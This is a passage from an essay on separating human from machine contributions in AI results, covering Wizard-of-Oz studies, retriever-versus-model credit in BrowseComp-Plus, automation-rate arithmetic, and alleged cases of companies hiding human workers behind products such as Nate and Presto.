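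Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method. I think this is right for the uncertainty inequality, where the old formulation left only three numbers to choose and every method had probably found the best ones. I am less sure about problems with many more possibilities. In the second autocorrelation inequality, a program can choose as many numbers as it likes, and ShinkaEvolve scored 0.8955 against 0.8795 for sequential sampling. When they limited the choice to ten numbers, the two methods scored almost the same (0.868 and 0.867), because all search methods can find the best answer in a small search space.

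Formulations vary widely in how much expertise they take. Berthold and colleagues needed only textbook definitions to formulate the problem of packing circles into a square. Packing regular polygons took some graduate-level knowledge of optimisation, and packing circles into an ellipse required a new formulation, which they regard as their main contribution to modelling. The solver did all the searching in each case, so someone who saw only the final packings could easily credit it with the mathematicians' idea.

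AlphaGeometry also depended on people to set up its problems. Trinh and colleagues translated each one into a special language, which could express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, even excluding combinatorial ones. For AlphaGeometry2, Gemini translated 33 of 44 problems correctly, and people had to do the rest. Medallists read the problems in ordinary language, so a comparison with them leaves out the translation work.

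Translation can still go wrong with much newer models. MechGeo used Claude Opus 4.8 to translate the 43 past IMO problems into Lean. In 14 cases the prover found a counterexample to the translated statement, usually because the translation had left out a condition that human readers take for granted, such as the corners of a parallelogram not all lying on one line. Experts corrected the 14 statements, and the prover then proved them all. The language model and the algebra software deserve the credit for those proofs and for exposing the errors, but the system needed the experts' corrections to get from the original problems to the proofs.

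Some records of AI mathematics do distinguish these cases. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries in a public register of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In data up to the end of June 2026, human–AI collaborations outnumber results from AI alone. But a reader can't tell from a label such as "collaboration" whether the person supplied the main idea or tidied up the proof.

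Gideoni and colleagues recommend that anyone who announces a discovery publish the prompt, the starting program and the formulation. Others can then run the same system without a particular hint, or give the hint to a simpler system, and see whether the discovery still happens.

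## Replacing a component with a person or a perfect stand-in

A replacement can also be better than the original component. If an agent fails because its search tool finds the wrong documents, an evaluator can give the agent the right ones and see whether it succeeds. The stand-in may be a person who does the component's job, or an *oracle*, which supplies the correct output, usually from an answer key. Either one shows how well the rest of the system would perform if that component worked.

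Researchers used people in this way long before language models, often because the component they wanted to study did not exist yet. In a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, participants use a system they believe is automatic, while a hidden person (the wizard) acts as one of its components. The name comes from the children's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a screen.

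Pettersson and Wik's (2014) history of the method, *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, goes back to a 1971 test of an airline ticket machine in which a human operator dealt with the booking system. In a 1975 experiment, managers typed questions in plain English to a supposedly perfect information system. The experimenter wrote the answers, and few of the managers realised this until they were told.

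### The listening typewriter

In the early 1980s, computers could not take dictation reliably. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, asked whether a machine that did it imperfectly would still be useful. Participants dictated letters into a microphone and saw the text appear on a screen, while a typist in the next room did the recognition. The system displayed XXXX in place of any word outside the permitted vocabulary.

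This let the researchers vary the quality of a machine that nobody had built. The vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited. Some participants had to pause between words, while others could speak continuously. Some versions looked at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. Gould and colleagues concluded that a machine with a large vocabulary might be useful even if its users had to pause between words. Such a machine would be easier to build, because separate words are easier to recognise than continuous speech.

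But the experiment gave no evidence that anyone could build such a machine, because the typist recognised the words using human hearing and knowledge of English. When Murray, Arnott and colleagues later returned to the question in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*, real speech recognisers were still not good enough, and researchers still usually used a hidden skilled typist.

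A wizard can also make the imagined component look worse than it would be. People talk faster than most typists can type, so a participant who dislikes the delay may be reacting to the typist. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* describes a partial repeat of the experiment with a shorthand machine instead of an ordinary keyboard. A trained operator can keep up with normal speech on such a machine, so this setup imitates a fast recogniser better.

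### How Kelley removed the wizard

Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, used a wizard to develop a program and then withdrew the wizard as the software improved. The program, called CAL, let people with little experience of computers manage their appointments by typing ordinary English. Kelley developed it in six steps:

1. Interview 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars.
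2. Write the functions that store and change appointments.
3. Have people type requests to a system with no language software at all. The experimenter, in another room, supplied all the understanding.
4. Use what those people typed to write a first version of the language software.
5. Have 15 more people use this version, one after another. The experimenter stepped in when the program made a mistake, and after each session Kelley added the words and phrasings it had missed. Difficult requests from earlier sessions served as a check that the changes had not broken anything.
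6. Once the program needed very few interventions, give it to six new people, with no help from the experimenter and no further changes.

Those six people entered 87 appointments. CAL stored three of them wrongly without anyone correcting it, so by the most generous count it handled 97% correctly. In nine other cases the user had to fix an error, the program gave up, or it needed to ask a question first. Also counting these as failures gives 86%. All three uncorrected errors came from one person, who typed times like "630" without a colon, so another six people could easily have produced a different figure.

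The percentages are a fair measure of the software because the experimenter had stopped helping. A score from the fifth step would have measured the program and the experimenter together. The test also needed new people because Kelley had fitted the program to the language of the 15 earlier participants. For instance, CAL failed on the date "6/83" because none of those 15 had written a date that way.

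Kelley had not known beforehand whether the list of words would stop growing. It levelled off after about ten one-hour sessions, and a typical participant used only one or two words that nobody else did. This was evidence that the component could be built, at least for calendars. It came from building the component, and the full simulation in the third step could not have provided it. Good, Whiteside and colleagues later applied the same procedure to an email program so that the software would handle more and more commands without its hidden operator.

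Zhang also planned not to intervene in Gemini's second Pokémon run, but that run used the same game as the first, whereas Kelley's last step used new test material.

### Keeping the simulation honest

*Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken-language systems, gives three conditions for a useful Wizard-of-Oz study. A person must be able to do the component's job at a realistic speed, which rules out heavy database work. The researchers need a detailed specification of how the future component will behave. Participants must keep believing they are dealing with a machine, so the wizard can use only knowledge that a computer might have, and a wizard who speaks needs an artificial-sounding voice.

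The specification is the hardest condition to meet because the wizard has to fail where the machine would fail. If the planned system will recognise 95% of words, the wizard should get about 5% wrong, at random and in the way a machine would, which the handbook describes as almost impossible for a person. If the wizard can type the words fast enough, software can insert the errors at the right rate, much as the XXXX display enforced the vocabulary limit in the listening typewriter.

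Wizards also understand things that the planned system would miss. The handbook's solution is to set a limit beforehand on how often this may happen, check the recordings, and discard any session that exceeds it. Researchers who do this should report how many sessions they discarded, since those may also be the hardest ones for a machine.

In *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg chose not to limit what their wizards understood, because they were studying how people write to a computer and thought nobody could predict the limits of future systems. An unrestricted wizard suits that question because it lets researchers find out what people would ask for. To find out how well a particular imperfect component would serve those people, researchers need a restricted wizard.

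Dahlbäck and colleagues did control the output. Their wizards chose from menus containing about 40 pages of prepared text, so replies were quick and similar in style, and the software logged each message with its time. For some applications the researchers ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions before they were satisfied. Even so, they found it hard to simulate a system that gives advice, because a wizard would answer the same question differently for different users, and sometimes for the same user.

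Wizards get tired, too. Pettersson and Wik report that one experienced wizard could manage about three sessions a day. They also cite a study in which wizards responded in different styles despite receiving the same training and instructions. Using several wizards keeps the result from depending on one person's habits but adds variation between sessions, so the record should show who ran each session.

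Finally, researchers should tell participants the truth afterwards. Dahlbäck and colleagues interviewed everyone, explained why they had used deception, and offered to destroy the data, and nobody complained. Customers of the companies that hid human workers behind automated products got no such explanation. The interviews also showed whether the deception had worked. In one set of 60 conversations, two people had been suspicious. Half of the 60 had known they were dealing with a person, so the relevant rate is presumably two in 30, which is still low.

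### What 54 robot studies left out

Hidden operators are common in robotics. Maure and Bruno (2025) note that many applications of socially assistive robots, which help people through conversation and other social contact, rely on a hidden operator because the technical problems are still unsolved.

Riek's *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (2012) reviewed 54 human-robot interaction (HRI) experiments from 2001 to 2011 in which a person, the "wizard", controlled some of the robot's behaviour. The wizard most often handled speech (72% of experiments), and handled non-verbal behaviour such as gestures in about half. Researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot say or do in 91% of the experiments, but limited what the wizard could recognise in only 11%.

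The gap between those two figures is a serious problem. If the wizard hears every word and sees every facial expression, the robot's replies depend on human perception and judgment, even when the wizard can choose from only 20 prepared phrases. An experiment like this can greatly overestimate how well the robot would perform with its own microphones and cameras.

Riek also found that two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors. About 5% reported training the wizard beforehand, and 24% reported using the method in repeated rounds of design, as Kelley had. Some researchers may have trained their wizards without reporting it.

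Riek therefore proposed a list of questions that every paper should answer. Those about the robot include which parts worked by themselves and which the wizard controlled. Those about the users cover how many there were, how the researchers recruited them, what instructions they received and whether they found the simulation convincing. The questions about the wizard are the most detailed. They cover how many wizards there were, who they were, whether they knew the hypothesis, what they could recognise and produce, how much training they had and how the researchers controlled for their mistakes. The remaining questions cover the setting, the scenarios and whether the paper discusses the limits of the method.

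It is easy to overlook whether the wizard knew the hypothesis. A wizard who knows that the friendly version of the robot is supposed to win may unintentionally give it slightly quicker or better replies.

### Language models as wizards

A language model can now take the wizard's place. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a chatbot that tries to persuade people to buy an electric car, switch their household to electric appliances or give to charity. To avoid exposing people to harmful messages, they first had it talk to other copies of GPT-4 that played the participants. Researchers would move on to real people only after checking those conversations and correcting any problems.

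The first stage produced 131 conversations of 25 messages each, some persuasive and others casual chat. The wizard's messages were almost never offensive, averaging 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wizard usually opened well, but some conversations later went off track, and messages became more alike as the conversations continued. Two copies of one model may repeat themselves in ways that a human participant would interrupt, so the repetition might not occur with real users.

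A language model can run hundreds of sessions without fatigue, using the same instructions and keeping a complete record. But it is less useful as a stand-in for a component that works, because it has failures of its own. If users dislike a chatbot that GPT-4 is simulating, the problem may be the idea for the chatbot or GPT-4's simulation of it.

If a human wizard succeeds, we also still don't know whether a machine could do the job. A language model's success shows that at least one can, at that model's price and speed. Fang and colleagues intended their wizard only to collect people's reactions, but a developer who liked the results could keep it as the product.

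The simulated participants in the first stage are also a substitution, with a machine replacing a person. In *The Oz of Wizard* (2009), Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati defended this kind of test for robots but distinguished rigorous models of human behaviour from simplified placeholders. GPT-4 with a name and some demographic details is probably closer to a placeholder. Doing well with such users shows that an agent can work with GPT-4, but people may be harder to deal with.

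### Changing the retriever in a search agent

The same reasoning applies to agents that answer questions by searching. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. When an agent answers these questions with a live search engine, an evaluator can't see how the engine selects its results, and both the engine and the web change between tests. A wrong answer could be due to the search engine or the model.

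*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that an evaluator can change the retriever without changing the model or the documents. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to find candidate web pages supporting each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them and looking for better ones. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents each. The collection also includes about 76 documents per question that look relevant but don't contain the evidence.

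For each search, the model saw the start of the top five documents, up to 512 tokens of each. One retriever was BM25, an older method that matches words. Another was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. For two models, Chen and colleagues also skipped the search and supplied all the supporting documents, which is an oracle substitution. These are the percentages of correct answers:

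| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | – |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | – |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | – |

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may have quite different weaknesses. But because the design tests each model with each retriever, we can divide the credit between them. Going from GPT-4.1 with BM25 to GPT-5 with the neural retriever adds 55.5 points. The better retriever adds 20.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 14.2 for GPT-5. The better model adds 41.3 points with BM25 and 34.7 with the neural retriever. Averaging each component's two gains gives Shapley values of 38.0 points for the model and 17.5 for the retriever.

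The fixed collection also helps measure the effect of training. *CAFE* (2026) reports that additional training raised a small model's rate of exact answers from 4.4% to 7.7%. The documents and retriever stayed the same, so the gain came from the training. However, the new method beat a more standard one by only 0.9 points, or about seven questions if the test used all 830.

### How much of the failure is retrieval?

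GPT-4.1 got 64.6% of the questions wrong with the neural retriever, but only 6.5% wrong when it was given the right documents. Supplying those documents therefore reduced failures by 90%. Annotators confirmed that the documents contained the answers to the questions GPT-4.1 still missed, so those failures were in the model's reasoning.

Giving Qwen3-32B the right documents fixed 81% of its failures. It still got 16.7% of all questions wrong, including 6 percentage points where the documents were too long for it to read at once. That leaves about 11 points of reasoning errors, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4.1. The gap between the two models shrinks from 25 points to 10 when they don't have to search.

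Supplying the documents replaces the retriever, but it also means that GPT-4.1 no longer has to come up with searches, decide when to stop, or tell good documents from misleading ones. The model can also read each document in full. We therefore can't conclude that the retriever caused 90% of its failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the last of these separately. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents during its search instead of reading only the first 512 tokens of each. This gain of about 8 points is due mainly to a choice in the scaffold, which cut the documents short to save money. When GPT-4.1 had all the right documents from the start, it answered about 50 more questions in every 100 correctly than it did by opening whole documents, and still got 6 or 7 wrong.

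The 50 points come from both bad retrieval and bad searching by the model, and the searching seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5 scored 35 points higher than GPT-4.1 with the same retriever and the same shortened documents. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and found 79% of the supporting documents, while GPT-4.1 made 9 and found 37%.

If the whole question is the search query, BM25's top 100 results include only 4.7% of the supporting documents. GPT-5 found 61.7% of them using BM25, with about 23 searches and at most five results from each, or about 116 results in all. The retriever was the same and the number of results was similar, so nearly all the improvement came from GPT-5's choice of queries. Much of what looks like a retrieval failure in a weaker model is therefore a failure to work out what to search for.

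Having a person or GPT-5 write the search queries, while GPT-4.1 reads the results and answers, could help show whether GPT-4.1 is weaker at searching or at using the results. If the score rose nearly to GPT-5's level, GPT-4.1's main weakness would be in searching. If it stayed low, the weakness would be in using the results.

Even then, both components may contribute to the same failure. Suppose an agent finds the right documents for 50% of questions and reasons correctly on 80%, and the two are independent. It answers 40% correctly. A perfect retriever would raise this to 80%, a gain of 40 points, and perfect reasoning would raise it to 50%, a gain of 10. But the agent fails on 60% of questions, and the remaining 10 points are questions where both components fail. Retrieval is responsible for 40 or 50 of the 60 points, depending on whether those shared failures are counted against it. Similarly,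 some of the questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong when given the right documents were probably ones where its search had failed too.

The size of the retriever's contribution also depends on the collection. Chen and colleagues added web pages to bring theirs to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size (they say about ten times), and reran two of the weaker models. The ranking of retrievers did not change, as they conclude, but the neural retriever's advantage over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 with Qwen3-32B, and from 6.5 to 3.6 with Search-R1, a model trained for searching. An evaluator could therefore use the smaller collection to find out which retriever is better, but not how much better it is.

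The scores with the right documents are also specific to these questions. Chen and colleagues dropped any question if they could not collect enough evidence for it, so every remaining question has an answer that someone could find and check. A model with perfect retrieval on the open web would face some questions without such clear evidence.

### What to record about human involvement

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the researchers at least know that they have a wizard. In agent tests, people often help without anyone counting them as a component. Zhang's hint about the lift key was one example, and another was the experts' correction of 14 translated statements for MechGeo. Riek's questions need only small changes to cover such cases. An evaluation should record:

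- which steps ran automatically, and where a person could act, approve or override;
- how many people took part, their expertise and training, whether they worked for the developer, and whether they knew the answers or the result that the evaluators expected;
- what those people could see, especially anything that the agent could not;
- what they could do, such as type freely, choose from a menu or only say yes or no, and how long they took;
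- every intervention, with its time and exact wording, in the transcript;
- every run that someone restarted or discarded, and why;
- human work done beforehand, such as translating problems, choosing questions or labelling documents;
- what users believed was automatic, and whether anyone told them otherwise afterwards;
- the score on new tasks with nobody helping, next to the score with help.

The unaided score is the most useful one for deciding what the software can do, as it was for CAL. It makes less sense for a system that is supposed to include a person, such as an assistant that must ask before it spends money. The evaluator could instead compare that system's scores when the person is an expert and when the person approves everything.

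Judging how much interventions helped requires knowing their wording as well as their number. Zhang gave only one hint, which sounds negligible, but without it Gemini might have stayed in the Rocket Hideout for a very long time.

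## Case reports of hidden human workers

Some companies have allegedly sold products that worked much like a Wizard-of-Oz study, without telling customers or investors. A *concealed operator* is a person who does work that a product's maker presents as automated, so customers and investors credit the software with what the operator did.

An outsider can't remove a hidden worker and measure how far performance falls, so most of the evidence comes from court papers, company filings and journalists. Criminal charges are only allegations until a court rules on them. A settled order contains a regulator's findings, but the company often neither admits nor denies them. A news story may rely on one or two unnamed employees.

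### Nate's shopping app

Nate was a New York start-up with an app for buying from any online shop. A user who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website would tap "buy" in the app, and Nate's AI would supposedly pick the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued him the same day.

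The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* summarises the indictment of Nate's founder, Saniger. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app completed purchases autonomously, when its automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", placed the orders by hand. Saniger had acquired AI from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) quotes the indictment's statement that automating purchases with AI "was always the goal" but "never the reality".

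The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor during the first round of fundraising that an order took 10 seconds on average. In February 2020, an employee of another investor asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger allegedly replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were placing virtually all the orders at that time. The two investors put in $4 million each within five weeks.

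Nate opened the app to the public in July 2020 and raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. On June 11, 2021, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month.

Few people inside the company could have known the rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing it, called the data a trade secret, and told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees. When he demonstrated the app to investors, engineers stood by to complete the purchases. He also gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could process the investors' orders promptly.

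In autumn 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger had the engineers build "bots", simpler programs that could buy only from websites they had been set up for. He had previously told investors that Nate did not use bots, and one of his pitch documents said that they crash whenever a shop changes its design. According to the SEC, a significant portion of orders then started to go through without manual work.

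Nate's automation rate rose even though, according to the government, its AI still could not reliably buy anything. An automation rate measures how much work is done without people, so it can't show by itself whether a rise came from a language model, a simple script or a deal with a retailer.

#### Where the case stands

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The most recent detailed account is *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. By then, Saniger had waived extradition from Spain and was free on a $250,000 bond. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and a status conference was set for November 5. The SEC's civil case was moving more slowly because the agency had to serve him with papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes the prosecution as the first over a company's claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

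The near-zero automation rate is therefore still an allegation. The Slack message is strong evidence for it, because the sender worked on the automation and had no obvious reason to understate the rate to the chief executive. But the complaint quotes only a few words of the message, and the defence may supply context that changes their meaning. Much of the legal argument will probably concern what Saniger knew and intended, which matters less for attribution than whether people placed the orders.

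### Presto's drive-through system

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto paid no financial penalty, according to *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* by White & Case, the law firm that represented the company.

Presto misled investors about two components. From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto, but Presto's filings called it "our technology". An investor who saw good results during that period would have credited Presto's engineers with Hi Auto's work, even if no human workers had been involved.

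Presto then began installing units with its own software. The software transcribed what each customer said and displayed the text to a human agent in a place such as the Philippines or India. The agent entered every order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. Presto nevertheless claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. In June 2023, it began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders by itself, but agents still entered about 70% of orders.

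In January 2023 a Presto executive complained internally that the company was advertising high accuracy when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was an exaggeration, because the software recognised customers' speech and the human agents turned the recognised speech into a correct order. In the 1980s, researchers had needed a hidden typist to simulate speech recognition.

### What an automation rate counts

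An automation rate is the share of tasks completed without any human action. Companies that publish one often count something slightly different, which can change the rate a great deal.

Presto told investors that over 95% of orders needed no "intervention". It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in entirely by an agent in Manila still counted as automated. Even by this definition, Presto disclosed in December 2023 that the average for its own technology was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%. When interventions by off-site agents are included, the automation rate was zero at most of these restaurants and about 30% at those testing the newer version.

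The unit matters as well. Suppose an order takes ten steps, such as finding the product page, choosing a size and entering an address, and the software completes each step unaided 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the share of orders that nobody touches is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A company could truthfully report that it had automated 95% of the steps while its staff worked on 40% of the orders. For 95% of orders to need no work from staff, the software would have to complete each step about 99.5% of the time.

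Failures often aren't independent. If one group of difficult websites causes all of them, the same 5% of orders may fail at every step, while the other 95% need no human help. At the other extreme, if no order fails at more than one step, people have to help with half of the orders. So a 95% success rate per step is compatible with anywhere from 50% to 95% of orders being completed without human help.

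Google could have advertised any of three accurate percentages as the automation rate of Duplex, its service that phones restaurants to book tables. It told the *New York Times* in May 2019 that people started about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the machine started. The machine therefore started about 75% of all calls and finished about 85% of those without help, so about 64% of all calls (0.75 × 0.85) had no human caller at any point.

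Leaving out some tasks can also raise the number. In his reply to the investor, Saniger excluded failures such as declined credit cards and out-of-stock items. That would be reasonable if the investor wanted to know how well the software worked, since no software can buy a product that has sold out. But these exclusions can't account for the 93% if people were placing virtually all the orders.

The automation rate also depends on how readily people step in. Presto's next chief executive, identified as Lefevre in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, thought the agents intervened too often and kept the AI from showing what it could do. Presto changed the settings to let the AI continue for longer. The software may have been able to finish many of the 70% of orders that agents had entered, though perhaps some of them wrongly. A system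 that never transfers an order to a person would have no human intervention even if half its orders were wrong, so an automation rate means little without the accuracy of the orders that nobody touched.

In 2024 Presto started a live test of a version of its ordering software without off-site workers. Restaurant Dive reported that this version called on restaurant staff only when the software detected that it could not complete an order. The test amounts to an ablation of the off-site workers. If Presto published order accuracy and the demands on restaurant staff with and without these workers, outsiders could see how much they had contributed. Presto did not answer Restaurant Dive's question about how it had made the software more autonomous.

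### Four jobs a person can do

"Human in the loop" can describe at least four kinds of work, and they have very different implications for what the machine can do.

A person may do the task itself, as Nate's purchasing assistants allegedly did. In that case, the results are not evidence that the machine can do the task. The machine might be unable to do it, or the company might have some working software that it doesn't use yet.

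If a person steps in only when the machine fails, the machine really can do the tasks it finishes alone, but those tasks will be easier than average. For example, if software books 64% of tables unaided, all in restaurants that keep to a simple conversation, it might manage almost none of the other 36% without help.

A person may instead check the machine's work, and the timing of the check matters. Suppose the machine gets 80% of orders right, and a checker corrects three quarters of its mistakes before the orders go out. Customers then see 95% accuracy, with 15 points coming from the checker. If the checker reviews the orders a week later, measuring accuracy but correcting nothing, customers see 80% accuracy, all of it from the machine.

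Labelling training data is different because it happens before the machine does the task. Someone who marks which shopper took which item in a thousand videos helps produce the model, but the model later processes video of new shoppers without human help. More labelling may still be needed when conditions change. Amazon told Fortune that changing the layout and product selection of its grocery stores would have required significant retraining of its checkout system.

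#### Amazon's Just Walk Out

That checkout system, Just Walk Out, uses cameras and sensors to record what shoppers take from the shelves and charges them after they leave. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its larger US grocery stores. Many people then came to believe that workers in India had been watching shoppers live and ringing up their purchases.

The story began with a much more modest report. Theo Wayt of The Information recalled that the outlet had written a year earlier about a team in India, which had more than 1,000 members in mid-2022. They labelled images and video to train the system and also double-checked some transactions. Few people noticed the report at the time. Wayt saw the later version as an example of how online media distort information.

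Amazon (2024) denied that its staff watched live video to generate receipts and described their job as labelling and annotation. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller answer when Del Rey (2024) interviewed him for *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said that people labelled training videos, audited a small sample for accuracy and looked at cases where the system's confidence was low. These are three of the four jobs, and the dispute is over how much of each people did.

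The best-known figure, which Retail Insight Network quotes from Wayt, is about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Other outlets changed its meaning slightly. Tabla, for example, reported that workers had to verify 700 of every 1,000 transactions. But one sale can need several reviews. If each reviewed sale needed two, 700 reviews would cover only 350 sales.

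Kumar thought 700 sounded high. He agreed that Amazon had tagged a large share of early transactions in its big stores, but said that this was for training and did not happen while the system was producing the receipt. If so, the reviews are weak evidence of how accurate the receipts would have been without them. But a target expressed per 1,000 sales suggests that Amazon saw the reviews as a routine part of running the stores. Both could be true if the same staff labelled training data and checked receipts. Kumar also said that people now reviewed only a small percentage of receipts, but he would not give the percentage. His claim could be right whatever happened in 2022. Amazon could largely settle the matter by publishing that percentage and how often a review changed the receipt.

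The wording of Amazon's explanation doesn't show whether it is true, because Saniger gave a similar one that prosecutors say was false. After journalists questioned Nate's use of AI, he allegedly told investors that the company relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". Another company could have said the same thing truthfully, and only records of who did what to each order would show whether it had.

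#### Builder.ai

Accounts of Builder.ai conflict even more. The London company sold custom-built apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. In 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* cited current and former employees in reporting that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated its use of AI and that human engineers did most of the work. After the company became insolvent in May 2025, a claim spread online that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be its AI.

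Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, initially believed that developers were secretly typing Natasha's answers, but changed his mind after talking to former engineers. They told him that a small team had built a real code generator on top of commercial language models, while many other developers wrote apps for customers.

Both reports may be right, because language models that could write useful code were not available in 2019. They also concern different claims. A company that employs hundreds of programmers to finish apps isn't necessarily hiding them, and Engineer.ai had advertised its method as "human-assisted". Customers needed to know how much of an app the software wrote, which can't be determined from the size of the workforce or the existence of a code generator.

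### How the cases came to light

In June 2022 Malique Morris reported in The Information that workers in the Philippines had entered customers' details by hand for a significant portion of Nate's 2021 transactions. The report relied on two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices and a third who knew about its fundraising. The government later made the stronger allegation that people placed nearly all the orders until that autumn. Prosecutors and the SEC, who could draw on internal messages, brought charges almost three years after the report.

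The investors had checked the product before that, but their checks did not reveal the human workers. Before one of them invested, Saniger arranged for its employee to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to go through. This showed only that the whole system, including any people in it, could complete an order. The employee also asked about human involvement but had no way to verify the answer.

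Presto's case became public mainly through its own filings, after the company knew that the SEC was investigating. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. Four weeks later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that human agents handled every order at most of the others. An analyst who covered the company's shares did not know how much of the work people did until the first disclosure. Several executives had known and had raised concerns privately.

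For Just Walk Out, journalists relied on people familiar with the system, and Amazon then confirmed part of what they had reported. When reporters asked about Duplex, Google confirmed that it used human callers. In the *New York Times*' tests of Duplex, one caller said he was not a robot, but the reporters learned that this was true only when Google told them. Of all these cases, this was the closest outsiders came to detecting a hidden person from the product's behaviour.

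### What an outsider could test

Delay is the sign of hidden human work with the most evidence. The Information reported that Nate sometimes placed orders hours after customers tapped the button, although Saniger had promised investors that purchases would take seconds. Day (2024) reported in *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* that Just Walk Out receipts could also take minutes to hours to arrive.

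Software can also be slow. Amazon said it was developing new computing equipment and algorithms to produce receipts faster, which suggests at least some of the delay came from the machines. A fast result is more informative than a slow one. If an app repeatedly fills in a long checkout form on an unfamiliar site in three seconds, no one is typing the details by hand, though a person might have prepared the site in advance or might correct the order later.

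Response delays would have done little to reveal Presto's human workers, because they worked while the customer was still talking and the customer expected a short pause anyway. Delays would also have misled a Nate investor on the VIP list, because the workers handled that investor's orders first. A tester should therefore use several new accounts with no connection to the investor, and compare the time of each tap with the time on the retailer's confirmation.

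The Nate case also gives some evidence that limits under load can point to hidden human workers. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports that a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021 and created a backlog of orders, after which Saniger had a second call centre set up in Romania. Such a storm would not normally slow down software on rented servers. Customers could see that their orders were late, but they would have needed to know where the workers were to recognise the cause.

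A tester could create a backlog deliberately. If 100 people each need three minutes per order, they can handle 2,000 orders an hour. Sending 4,000 in one hour would leave 2,000 waiting, and the last customer would wait an extra hour. A well-designed program could add servers and recover much sooner. The test's weaknesses are that it takes many orders and that websites also limit how fast a program may buy from them.

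A small load test could easily fail to detect human workers. Saniger reportedly pitched investors a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day, but 200 people spending five minutes on each order could complete 19,200 in an eight-hour shift. With hundreds of contractors, Nate might have passed a test at the advertised volume without automating anything.

Patterns by time of day are a plausible clue, but none of these cases came to light that way. A service that slows down every night in one time zone, or on one country's public holidays, may depend on people there. Round-the-clock shifts at a call centre would hide the pattern, and customers' habits could create a similar one, because systems tend to be slower when busy. The Philippine storm is better evidence of a link to a place, since it was unrelated to how much American customers were shopping.

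Human-like errors are no better as evidence of a hidden worker. Someone who types hundreds of addresses a day will sometimes swap two digits or skip a line, while a conventional program tends to repeat the same mistake, as Kelley's calendar program did with times like "630". Sending the same unusual request many times might therefore distinguish a person from a conventional program. This test works less well with language models because their answers vary between attempts and they can imitate human mistakes. At Presto, an order might contain a speech-recognition error, a human agent's typing error or both.

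Company records can reveal hidden workers more clearly than the system's behaviour does. White & Case note that Nate's contractors were allegedly told to remove the company's name from their social media profiles. This was presumably because an investor could have found them by searching for it. Presto listed a failure to "optimize the number of human agents" among the business risks in its filings. An investor can ask for the bills from outsourcing firms and compare them with the number of orders. If the bills rise in proportion to orders, people are probably doing a fixed amount of work on each order.

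A buyer can also insist on a better test, choosing a random hour, asking the company to disconnect its operators, and submitting new orders from accounts the company doesn't recognize while an independent observer watches the logs. Saniger's engineers could not have kept such a demonstration from failing. The company may reasonably object that this would disrupt service for its customers, so it may have to run the test on a separate copy of the system.

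### Why the cases can't show how common this is
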